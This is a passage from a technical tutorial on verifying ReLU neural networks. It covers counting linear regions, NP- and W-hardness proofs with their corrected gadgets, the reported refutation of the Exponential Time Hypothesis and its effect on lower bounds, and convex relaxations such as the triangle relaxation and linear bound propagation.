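The last pattern is empty because x would have to be at most 0 and at least 0.5. The largest of the remaining maxima is 0.5, so the property z ≤ 0.6 holds. This procedure is sound and complete, and it uses only linear programming.

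Each non-empty pattern contributes one polytope of solutions, so the solution set of the encoding is a union of polytopes. In the running example, the polytopes are three line segments joined end to end, with a bend at each joint. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses this structure to define the networks it studies, requiring that the inputs divide into polyhedra on each of which the network is linear.

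The difficulty is that n ReLUs have 2ⁿ possible patterns. A general logic solver could work through the cases created by the "or" in each ReLU, but Katz and colleagues report that such solvers often run into the exponential worst case, which limits this approach to very small networks.

### How many pieces there are

Most patterns are usually empty. Each ReLU in the first layer divides the input space along the flat surface where its p is 0. With two inputs, these surfaces are lines, and three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, although three ReLUs have eight patterns. In general, n flat surfaces cut a d-dimensional space into at most

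```
C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)
```

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) traces this bound to Zaslavsky in 1975 and notes that a network with one hidden layer can attain it. For the running network, it gives 1 + 2 = 3, which is the number of non-empty patterns in the table.

Inside each of these regions, the first layer is linear, so the second layer's ReLUs again cut along flat surfaces. The formula therefore limits how many parts each region can split into, and the same holds for every later layer. Multiplying the layers' bounds together gives an upper bound for the whole network, which *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (2025) states in full. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues,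 2026) gives a simpler version. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers (counting the output layer) and at most n neurons per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions.

For the aircraft networks, n = 50, d = 5 and ℓ = 7:

| Way of counting | Number of pieces |
|---|---|
| all patterns, 2³⁰⁰ | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| n^((ℓ−1)d) = 50³⁰ | about 9 × 10⁵⁰ |
| product of the layers' bounds, 2,369,936⁶ | about 2 × 10³⁸ |

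The geometric bounds reduce the number of activation patterns by more than 50 orders of magnitude, but still leave far too many to check. At a billion LPs per second, solving 2 × 10³⁸ LPs would take more than 10²¹ years. The bounds also depend heavily on the number of inputs. If a network has at least as many inputs as first-layer neurons, the formula for that layer gives 2ⁿ, so it rules out no patterns. This is often the case for image classifiers.

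Enumerating the regions can be realistic for a network with few inputs and few layers. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that works layer by layer, keeping a list of regions and the linear function that the network computes on each. For every region, it finds the surfaces where the next layer's ReLUs switch, cuts the region along them, and uses linear programming to discard parts with no interior. At the end, it solves one LP per region for each linear constraint in the property. For fixed d and ℓ, the running time is polynomial in the width n, though the exponent is (ℓ−1)d. Other algorithms start in one region and repeatedly move to neighbouring regions until they have found them all. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists several of these.

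All these figures are upper bounds, and typical networks may have far fewer pieces. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) cites Hanin and Rolnick's result that the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. A verification query also covers a limited set of inputs, often a small box around one point. But a particular trained network can differ greatly from the average, and a proof has to cover every piece that contains any of the query's inputs.

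Two neighbouring pieces can compute the same function. The network z = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has one non-empty pattern for positive x and another for negative x, but its output is x in both cases. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that a network never has more linear regions than non-empty activation regions. A solver that works through the patterns may therefore handle more cases than the function has linear regions.

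### What happens to the guarantees of linear programming

Linear programs are tractable because some vertex attains the optimum, every local optimum is global, and infeasibility has a short proof. These properties still hold within a single piece, but not all of them are guaranteed to hold on the union of the pieces.

The optimum is still at a vertex of one of the pieces, so the search remains finite. But nothing indicates in advance which piece contains it, and checking the corners of the input range is no longer enough. The network in the running example outputs 0 at both ends of its range and reaches its maximum at x = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches. Once the solver has fixed a pattern, the simplex method searches only that pattern's polytope.

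Local optima cause more trouble. The running example network outputs 0 for every x from −1 to 0, and from any x below 0, no small step in either direction changes the output. A search using the rule that works for LPs could stop there and report a maximum of 0. Bunel and colleagues make the same point about gradient descent, which can't establish whether the point where it stops is a global minimum.

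Local search can be misleading, as in the earlier version of this network with an added spike, which reaches 1.29 at x = 0.71. Suppose a search starts at a random x and takes small steps for as long as z increases. Half of all starting points lie on the flat stretch, where the search never moves. Another 35% lie between 0 and 0.70, where the search climbs to z = 0.5 and stops. The remaining 15% lead to the spike, but only if the steps are too small to jump over it. This is still much better than testing random inputs. Local search is a good way to find violations, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Li and colleagues observe that attacks on image classifiers also often get trapped in poor local optima.

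Infeasibility now needs a proof for every piece. For the query z ≥ 0.6 on the running network, the four patterns give four contradictions:

```
inactive, inactive:   z = 0                     so  0 ≥ 0.6
active, inactive:     z = x      and x ≤ 0.5    so  0.5 ≥ 0.6
active, active:       z = 1 − x  and x ≥ 0.5    so  0.5 ≥ 0.6
inactive, active:     x ≤ 0      and x ≥ 0.5    so  0 ≥ 0.5
```

Each contradiction is a small instance of Farkas' lemma, and a proof for the whole query has to cover all four cases. With 300 ReLUs, there could be up to 2^300 cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that always avoids this exponential growth.

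One proof can sometimes cover several patterns, though, and practical solvers depend on this. If the first ReLU is inactive, then z = −2·f2, and f2 ≥ 0 gives z ≤ 0 whether or not the second ReLU is active. If the first ReLU is active, then z = x − 2·f2. Adding f2 ≥ 0 and f2 ≥ x − 1/2 gives 2·f2 ≥ x − 1/2, and therefore z ≤ 1/2, again in both cases of the second ReLU. These two proofs cover all four patterns and use only the convex half of the second ReLU, which is enough for this query.

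### An early workaround: staying inside one piece

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, avoided the union of polytopes by searching only one of them. They wanted to measure how far an image is from the nearest image to which the network gives a different label, where distance means the largest change to any pixel. They ran the network on the original image, noted which ReLUs were active, and required every ReLU to stay in that state. What remains is an LP that minimises the distance. They call this a convex restriction, the opposite of a relaxation, because it removes true solutions instead of adding false ones. (The formula printed for this step swaps the two outputs. An active ReLU should get f = p and an inactive one f = 0.)

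To save time, they also looked only for images that get the network's second-choice label, instead of trying every other label. And they first solved the LP with just its equations, then added the inequalities the solution violated and solved it again. This cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds on a network that reads handwritten digits.

On that network, the LP found an adversarial example (a slightly changed image that gets a different label) within 20 of the 255 brightness levels for 7.15% of test images. An earlier method based on local search found one for only 1.32%. Bastani and colleagues then retrained the network on adversarial examples from the local search. The local search's figure fell to 0.99%, an apparent improvement of a quarter, but the LP's figure barely moved, to 6.97%. The network had mostly learned to resist the local search. Retraining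 on the LP's examples brought the LP's figure down to 5.03%.

The restriction worked well for finding violations, but it cannot rule them out, because the nearest adversarial example may lie in another piece or have a label that the search never tried. The computed distance can be too large but never too small, so the network can look more robust than it is. Katz and colleagues therefore describe this approach as verifying only an approximation of the desired property.

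The error can be large in the running network. The property z ≤ 0.4 is false for x between 0.4 and 0.6. If the search starts from x = −0.5, both ReLUs are inactive, so it stays between −1 and 0, where z is always 0. The LP is infeasible, which would suggest that no violation exists at any distance. If the search starts from x = 0.3, which lies in a different piece, the same method finds violations just above x = 0.4.

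## How hard exact verification is in the worst case

Checking every activation pattern answers any query, but a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that exact verification is NP-complete, which means no method is fast on every network unless P = NP. The theorem is correct, although each half of their proof had a gap.

### What NP-complete means

The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof, called a witness, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For a verification query, "yes" means SAT, and the obvious witness is a violating input.

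A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B can then be used to solve A quickly too. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most researchers believe P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

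A violating input is a short proof of SAT, but no known kind of proof is short for every UNSAT answer. If one existed, the "no" answers of every problem in NP would have short proofs too, which most researchers doubt. Some papers call verification coNP-hard instead of NP-hard because they define the problem as deciding whether the property holds, rather than whether some input violates it.

### From logic formulas to networks

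Katz and colleagues reduce from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which is an "or" of three literals, and a literal is a true/false variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this example:

```
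(X0 or X1 or X2)  and  (not X0 or X1 or not X2)  and  (not X1 or X2 or X3)
```

The reduction builds a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It assembles the network from small parts called gadgets:

```
NOT:   1 − x
OR:    1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2 − x3)
AND:   y1 + y2 + … + ym,   required to equal m
```

Only OR needs a ReLU. If all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If any literal is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs exactly 1. A plain sum of the literals would not work, because a clause with two true literals would contribute 2 and could offset a false clause elsewhere.

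The output of the network is the number of true clauses. For the example formula:

| X0, X1, X2, X3 | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The query is whether the output can be 3. It is 3 in the second row, so the formula is satisfiable. The network is about as large as the formula, so building it takes polynomial time. A fast verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, provided that every input is exactly 0 or 1.

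### The gadget that accepted every input

That last condition is the difficult part. Linear constraints can keep an input between 0 and 1, but they cannot exclude the values in between, because any convex set that contains 0 and 1 also contains 0.5. Katz and colleagues therefore added another gadget for each input, with a very small number ε:

```
max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε),   required to lie between 0 and ε
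```

They claimed that an input between 0 and 1 meets this requirement only if it lies within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange found a counterexample, x = 2ε, where the gadget outputs 0. They add that for any ε up to 1/2, every x between 0 and 1 meets the requirement. The gadget's largest output is ε, which it reaches only at 0 and 1, so an upper limit of ε doesn't exclude any of these inputs.

The mistake breaks the reduction because it makes the query SAT for every formula. If every input is 0.5, every literal is also 0.5, negated or not. Each OR gadget then computes 1 − max(0, 1 − 1.5) = 1, so every clause counts as true. For example, no assignment satisfies (X or X or X) and (not X or not X or not X), but the network accepts x = 0.5.

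Sälzer and Lange replace the gadget with one whose output has to be 0:

```
max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2  =  |x − 1/2| − 1/2
```

This is 0 only if x is exactly 1/2 away from 1/2, that is, at x = 0 and x = 1. The journal version of *Reluplex*, published in 2021, contains a different repair. It keeps the original gadget but requires the output to lie between ε/2 and ε. With ε = 0.1, the three versions compare as follows:

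| x | Original gadget | Accepted in 2017 (0 to 0.1) | Accepted in 2021 (0.05 to 0.1) | Sälzer and Lange's gadget (must be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | yes | yes | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0 | yes | no | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | yes | no | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | yes | yes | 0 |

The 2021 repair still lets inputs differ from 0 or 1 by up to ε/2, so the network's output is no longer an exact count of true clauses. A true clause may contribute slightly less than 1, and a false one may contribute up to 3ε/2. The proof therefore requires ε to be less than 2/(m + 3) for m clauses, which keeps the total error below 1.

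### The activation pattern as a witness

The other half of the theorem is that verification is in NP. Katz and colleagues use the violating input as the witness, since one can check it by running the network. But a witness must be short, and a real number can have any number of digits. Their proof does not rule out a network whose only violating inputs take exponentially long to write down.

Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead, which takes one bit per ReLU. Given the pattern, the query is an LP, which is solvable in polynomial time. In the running example, the query z ≥ 0.4 has the witness "first ReLU active, second inactive". The checker solves the corresponding LP and finds an x between 0.4 and 0.5.

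The 2022 version of Sälzer and Lange's paper also fills the gap in the argument of Katz and colleagues. If an LP with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one with only polynomially many digits. So if any input violates the property, a short one does, and the argument works with this step added. Sälzer and Lange note that the journal version of *Reluplex* still lacked the step. They also extend the result to every activation function made of finitely many linear pieces, where the witness specifies one piece per neuron.

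Verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, because with k ReLUs there are at most 2^k LPs to solve. Verifying a network with ten ReLUs requires solving at most 1,024 LPs, even if the network has thousands of inputs and purely linear neurons.

### Largest cuts

A second hardness proof uses graph cuts instead of logic gadgets. A cut divides the nodes of a graph into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. Deciding whether a graph has a cut of at least a given size is NP-complete.

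Give every node i an input xi between 0 and 1, and let the network add up the differences along the edges:

```
z  =  sum over all edges {i, j} of  max(0, xi − xj) + max(0, xj − xi)
   =  sum over all edges {i, j} of  |xi − xj|
```

This network has one hidden layer, with two ReLUs per edge. Its output z is a convex function, so it reaches its maximum over the box at a corner, where every input is 0 or 1. At a corner, an edge contributes 1 if its ends have different values and 0 otherwise, so z is the size of a cut. Every cut corresponds to a corner, so the maximum of z is the size of the largest cut.

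For a triangle, z = |x1 − x2| + |x1 − x3| + |x2 − x3|:

| Corner (x1, x2, x3) | Edges cut | z |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 1) | none | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 1) | 1–2 and 1–3 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1) | 1–2 and 2–3 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) or (1, 1, 0) | 1–3 and 2–3 | 2 |

The maximum is 2. Each of the three terms can reach 1, but not all at once, because two of the three nodes must share a group. Proving z ≤ 2.5 therefore requires considering the terms together.

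The minimum of z is 0 for every graph, since all inputs can be equal. The output weights are all positive, so the network is input-convex and a single LP finds its minimum. The cut example shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the maximum for all such networks unless P = NP.

### How little a hard network needs

The networks in the 3-SAT proof have several layers and many outputs. Sälzer and Lange merged the gadgets into a network with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, it computes

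```
y  =  sum over variables of |xi − 1/2|
      −  sum over clauses of max(0, 1 − (sum of the clause's literals))
```

With inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. At such inputs, the second sum subtracts 1 for each false clause. The output can therefore reach n/2 if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The contradictory formula above has one variable, so y would have to reach 1/2, but its maximum is 1/6, at x = 1/3 and x = 2/3.

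Verification stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias is 0, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, whatever the two numbers are. It also stays NP-hard if each ReLU has only one input, as long as other neurons may be linear. In that case, the ReLUs only force each network input to be 0 or 1, and the clauses become output constraints that require the literals in each clause to add up to at least 1.

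A small set of inputs does not make the problem easier in the worst case, as Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. They take the cut network, give each edge a weight that may be negative, and ask whether any input makes the output positive. Such an input exists exactly when some cut has a positive total weight, and deciding whether there is such a cut is NP-complete.

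With negative weights, the function is no longer convex, so the argument about corners fails. Froese and colleagues instead express every input as a combination of cuts. One way to picture this is that each threshold t defines a cut between the nodes with xi > t and the rest. The difference |xi − xj| is the length of the range of thresholds that separate i from j. The output is therefore the sum of the cuts' weights, each multiplied by the length of the range of thresholds that produce that cut. In the triangle with x = (0, 0.3, 1), thresholds between 0 and 0.3 separate node 1 from the others and contribute 0.3 × 2. Thresholds between 0.3 and 1 separate node 3 and contribute 0.7 × 2, so the total is 2. If the output is positive, at least one of these cuts has a positive weight.

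The network has no biases, so multiplying all the inputs by a positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor. If any input gives a positive output, then so does one arbitrarily close to 0. Suitable biases can move this behaviour from 0 to any other point and shift the output to any threshold. Verification is thus hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and on any input set that contains a small ball, however tiny. In a robustness query, reducing the permitted change δ does not improve the worst case. (Froese and colleagues describe the combination of one hidden layer and one output as an open case. Sälzer and Lange had in fact already settled it for inputs between 0 and 1, so the new part is the arbitrary input set.)

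In their 2026 paper, Froese and colleagues show that approximating a network's maximum to within any constant factor is also NP-hard. Even an estimate that could be off by a factor of 100 would still show whether the maximum is 0 or positive.

### Networks with few inputs

All these reductions use networks whose number of inputs grows with the formula or graph, so they do not rule out a fast method for networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, which have five. Enumerating the linear regions takes polynomial time when the number of layers ℓ and the number of inputs d are fixed, but the exponent of the width n is (ℓ−1)d, which grows with d.

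A better algorithm would confine d to a separate factor. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time g(d)·N^c, where N is the size of the problem, g is any function and c is a constant that doesn't depend on d. For one hidden layer with n = 1,000 and d = 5, n^d is 10¹⁵, whereas 2^d·n², which has the FPT form, is 32 million.

The W-hierarchy is a sequence of classes, W[1], W[2] and so on, that computer scientists use to show that such an algorithm probably doesn't exist. Its definition uses Boolean circuits, which consist of AND, OR and NOT gates. A gate is large if it has at least three inputs. The weft of a circuit is the largest number of large gates on any path from an input to the output. Consider the question of whether a circuit outputs 1 for some input with exactly k ones, where k is the parameter. W[t] contains the problems that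 reduce to this question for circuits of weft t and bounded depth, with the new parameter bounded in terms of the old one. The classes are nested:

```
FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ …
```

Most researchers believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before. A problem is W[t]-hard if every problem in W[t] reduces to it in this way. An FPT algorithm for a W[1]-hard problem would imply FPT = W[1].

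Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ℓ-layer network ever has a positive output is W[ℓ−1]-hard when the parameter is the input dimension d. Since ℓ counts the output layer, the problem is W[1]-hard for one hidden layer, and each further layer raises the hardness by one level. An exact verifier that runs in time f(d) times a polynomial in the network's size is therefore unlikely to exist, even for one hidden layer.

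The basic reduction starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours. The problem is to decide whether one can choose one node of each colour so that an edge joins every pair of chosen nodes. The network has only k inputs, one per colour, and each input's value represents the node chosen for that colour. The network's maximum output is k + k(k−1)/2 if a suitable choice exists, and at least 1 lower otherwise.

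The challenge is to recognise an edge using only one hidden layer. Each ReLU in that layer receives only a weighted sum of the inputs, so it can't process two inputs separately. The proof solves this by numbering the nodes with a Sidon set, a set of positive integers in which all pairwise sums are different. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but 1, 2, 3 and 4 do not, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. The sum of two inputs then identifies a pair of nodes.

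Froese and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the depth is not restricted. The running example gives an idea of why. As x goes from 0 to 1, twice the network's output, 2z, rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding 2z into a second copy of the network produces two such peaks, and each further copy doubles the number of peaks. Twenty copies contain only 40 ReLUs, but the resulting function of one variable has more than a million linear pieces.

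Some other questions about ReLU networks are easier in this respect. One is whether a single ReLU layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Deciding this is coNP-complete, but a 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues gives an algorithm whose running time is (d+1)^d times a polynomial, so the problem is in FPT with respect to d.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

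A proof that a problem is NP-hard does not show how slow the best algorithm for it must be. To get more precise lower bounds on running time, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n, such as n/log n.

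The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, its algorithm even counts all the satisfying assignments, in subexponential time and polynomial memory. The proof also has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound, but one that still refutes ETH. Anthropic released its own refutation within hours. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

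Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on ETH, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. The two papers by Froese and colleagues are affected in part, because they contain results that rest on different assumptions:

| Result | Assumption | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification has no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
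| With one hidden layer, no algorithm takes time g(d)·N^c | FPT ≠ W[1] | still conditional on an open assumption |
| For fixed depth, the exponent of n must grow at least in proportion to d | ETH | no longer supported |
| For fixed d, the exponent of n must grow at least in proportion to ℓ | ETH | no longer supported |
| Deciding whether a layer of m ReLUs is injective takes more than 2^o(m+d) steps | ETH | no longer supported |

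The results that assumed ETH are still valid as conditional statements, but ETH is false, so they no longer rule anything out. The September 2026 revision of the paper by Froese and colleagues calls region enumeration "essentially optimal" under ETH. That conclusion is no longer supported, and a considerably faster algorithm might exist, although the refutation of ETH doesn't provide one.

The status of the W-hardness results is less clear. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so it was a reason to believe that the two classes differ. The refutation of ETH removes that reason, but it does not show that FPT = W[1], because a false hypothesis can have true consequences. It does not settle P versus NP either, because the new algorithm takes more than polynomial time.

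A faster 3-SAT algorithm also does not directly give a faster verifier. The reductions above turn 3-SAT formulas into networks, so they only show that a fast verifier could be used to solve 3-SAT quickly. Verification is in NP, so networks can also be translated into formulas, but the translation can make the problem larger. Suppose it turns n ReLUs into n² Boolean variables, and a 3-SAT algorithm takes 2^(m/log₂ m) steps for m variables. A network with 300 ReLUs then becomes a formula with 90,000 variables, which takes about 2^5,500 steps to solve, while trying every activation pattern requires solving only 2^300 LPs.

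In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Ryan Williams of MIT calls the refutation of ETH a theoretical result for now and adds that it opens the possibility of much more efficient computing in many areas. Williams had long doubted ETH and is helping to organise an independent review of the proofs.

### From the worst case to trained networks

A hardness theorem concerns how the running time of methods that must work on every network increases as networks grow, and it gives no lower bound on the time needed for any particular network. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, is also NP-hard. Yet Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how researchers solved an instance with 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found the route in March 2003, but proving that no shorter one exists took until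 May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. In verification, too, proving that there is no violation is harder than finding one.

Exponential growth can also be harmless at a given size. An algorithm that takes 1.01ⁿ steps is exponential, but for n = 300 that is only about 20 steps. At the same n, 1.1ⁿ is about 2.6 trillion and 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. NP-hardness doesn't determine which of these growth rates a solver has on the networks people actually train.

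Worst-case hardness does not establish whether trained networks are hard or easy to verify. Sälzer and Lange point out in their 2021 paper that ordinary networks easily meet the structural conditions for hardness, such as having one hidden layer and weights of both signs. They conclude that a practically relevant class of networks with a polynomial-time verification algorithm is unlikely to be found. But the hard networks in a class may not be ones that training produces.

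The hard constructions look untypical in one respect. When Froese and colleagues place a hard instance inside a tiny box, they choose the biases so that every ReLU has p = 0 at the same point. Because all the ReLUs switch there, shrinking the box around that point never fixes the state of any of them. In a trained network, a given input will rarely lie exactly where even one ReLU switches, so a small enough box around it usually leaves every ReLU in a single state. In a larger box, some ReLUs may still switch, and the number of patterns to check depends only on those. If the input bounds fix 280 of 300 ReLUs, at most 2²⁰ patterns remain, or about a million LPs. Katz and colleagues likewise found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs in the aircraft networks.

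## Bounding each neuron and relaxing the ReLU to linear inequalities

A solver computes bounds l ≤ p ≤ u on each pre-activation to find out which ReLUs can switch within the allowed inputs. If both bounds have the same sign, the ReLU is a linear equation. For the other ReLUs, the solver uses the bounds to replace f = max(0, p) with three linear inequalities. The query then becomes an LP, which is fast to solve but sometimes gives no definite answer.

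### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest way to get bounds is to push ranges through the network one layer at a time. The largest value of a weighted sum comes from the upper end of each range with a positive weight and the lower end of each range with a negative one. The smallest value comes from the opposite ends. For the running network:

```
x   in [−1, 1]
p1  in [−1, 1]          f1 in [0, 1]
p2  in [−1.5, 0.5]      f2 in [0, 0.5]
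z   in [0 − 2·0.5, 1 − 2·0]  =  [−1, 1]
```

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, write the same rule for a whole layer. If the layer's inputs lie between the vectors l and u, then its outputs before the ReLU lie within

```
W(l + u)/2 + b  ±  |W|(u − l)/2
```

where |W| is the weight matrix W without its minus signs. The first part propagates the midpoints of the ranges and the second part propagates their half-widths, so the whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice. For the aircraft networks, that is roughly 26,000 multiplications.

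The bounds are valid but often loose, because interval arithmetic treats the values in a layer as if they could vary independently. In the running network, z = 1 would require f1 = 1 and f2 = 0, but f1 is 1 only at x = 1, where f2 is 0.5. The bounds can be loose even when no ReLU can switch. For x between 0.5 and 1, both ReLUs are active and z = 1 − x, so z lies between 0 and 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.5 to 1.

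### Stable ReLUs

A ReLU with l ≥ 0 is always active, so f = p. A ReLU with u ≤ 0 is always inactive, so f = 0. Both kinds are stable, and the solver can replace their conditions with these exactly equivalent linear equations. Only the unstable ReLUs, with l < 0 < u, remain non-linear.

On the full input range from −1 to 1, both ReLUs in the running network are unstable. If a query covers only inputs from 0.1 to 0.4, then p1 lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and p2 lies between −0.4 and −0.1. Both ReLUs are now stable, the first active and the second inactive. The network reduces to z = x, so solving one LP answers the query exactly.

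Loose bounds are enough to show that a neuron is stable, as long as they have the right sign. A solver can start with interval arithmetic and compute tighter bounds only for the neurons that still look unstable. The values of the bounds also matter in the relaxation below and as the "big-M" constants in encodings with binary variables.

### The triangle relaxation

Between the bounds of an unstable ReLU, its graph runs from (l, 0) along the axis to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The convex half of the condition, f ≥ 0 and f ≥ p, already limits f from below. The bounds now also provide a limit from above, because the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) never passes below the graph. This gives three linear inequalities:

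```
f ≥ 0
f ≥ p
f ≤ u·(p − l)/(u − l)
```

Ehlers (2017) introduced these constraints in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* as part of a verifier called Planet. The constraints describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the ReLU's graph, so every convex set that contains the graph also contains the triangle. Therefore, no convex relaxation that uses only p and f can be tighter.

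The triangle has a base of length |l| on the axis and a height of u, so its area is |l|·u/2. The vertical gap between its top edge and the ReLU is largest at p = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the relaxation allows any f from 0 to |l|·u/(|l| + u). Halving both bounds divides the area by four and the gap by two. If either bound reaches 0, the triangle shrinks to a line segment and the ReLU is stable.

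In the running network, the upper limits are:

| ReLU | l | u | Upper limit on f | Area | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | −1 | 1 | f1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second | −1.5 | 0.5 | f2 ≤ (x + 1)/4 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

These constraints are redundant when added to the exact ReLU conditions, but they also help a solver discard cases that have no solution early. Ehlers tested this on 500 queries about a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The general-purpose solvers Gurobi and Yices were too slow for practical use on the plain encoding. With the triangle constraints added, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases.

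### A maximum that no input reaches

The relaxed version of the running example is an ordinary LP:

```
maximise   z = f1 − 2·f2
subject to −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
           f1 ≥ 0    f1 ≥ x          f1 ≤ (x + 1)/2
           f2 ≥ 0    f2 ≥ x − 1/2    f2 ≤ (x + 1)/4
```

For a given x, z is largest when f1 is as large as possible and f2 is as small as possible. Up to x = 0.5, f2 can be 0, so z can reach (x + 1)/2. Beyond that, f2 is at least x − 1/2, and the upper limit on z becomes 1.5 − 1.5x, which falls as x increases. The maximum of z is therefore 0.75, at x = 0.5, f1 = 0.75 and f2 = 0.

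No input produces this point. At x = 0.5, the real network has f1 = 0.5 and outputs 0.5. The property z ≤ 0.6 is true, but the relaxation cannot prove it because the LP with z ≥ 0.6 has solutions. It could prove z ≤ 0.8.

If the relaxed LP is infeasible, the query is UNSAT, because any real solution would also satisfy the relaxation. If the LP is feasible, running the network on the x it returns sometimes reveals a real violation. When it doesn't, as here, the answer is "unknown", so the method is sound but not complete.

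The error comes entirely from the first ReLU, since the convex half of the second is enough for this query. It also depends on how the network computes its function. The following network has the same output as the running one for every x between −1 and 1, but its two ReLUs come one after the other:

```
z = max(0, x − 2·max(0, x − 1/2))
```

With the triangle relaxation, the outer ReLU's pre-activation is at most 0.5, so its output is too. The relaxation now proves z ≤ 0.6. Whether a proof succeeds can therefore depend more on the network's weights than on the function it computes.

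### Linear bound propagation

Interval arithmetic ignores the dependence between neurons that share the same input. Linear bound propagation keeps this information by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of plain numbers. Two well-known versions are CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*) and DeepPoly (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*). Baader and colleagues describe the two as mathematically identical.

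Two lines bound each unstable ReLU, one from above and one from below. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line gives the bound f ≥ a·p, where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. Computing an upper bound on the output then takes four steps.

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's post-activations.
2. Replace each f that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each f that has a negative coefficient with its lower line.
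3. Substitute the equations for p and collect terms, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's post-activations.
4. Repeat until only the inputs are left, then take the largest value over the input box.

For a lower bound, the two lines swap roles. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) calls this procedure backsubstitution. On the running network it takes one round:

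```
z = f1 − 2·f2
  ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2a·(x − 1/2)
  = 1/2 + a + (1/2 − 2a)·x
```

The result depends on the slope a of the second ReLU's lower line:

| a | Upper bound as a function of x | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (x + 1)/2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 − 1.5x | 3 |

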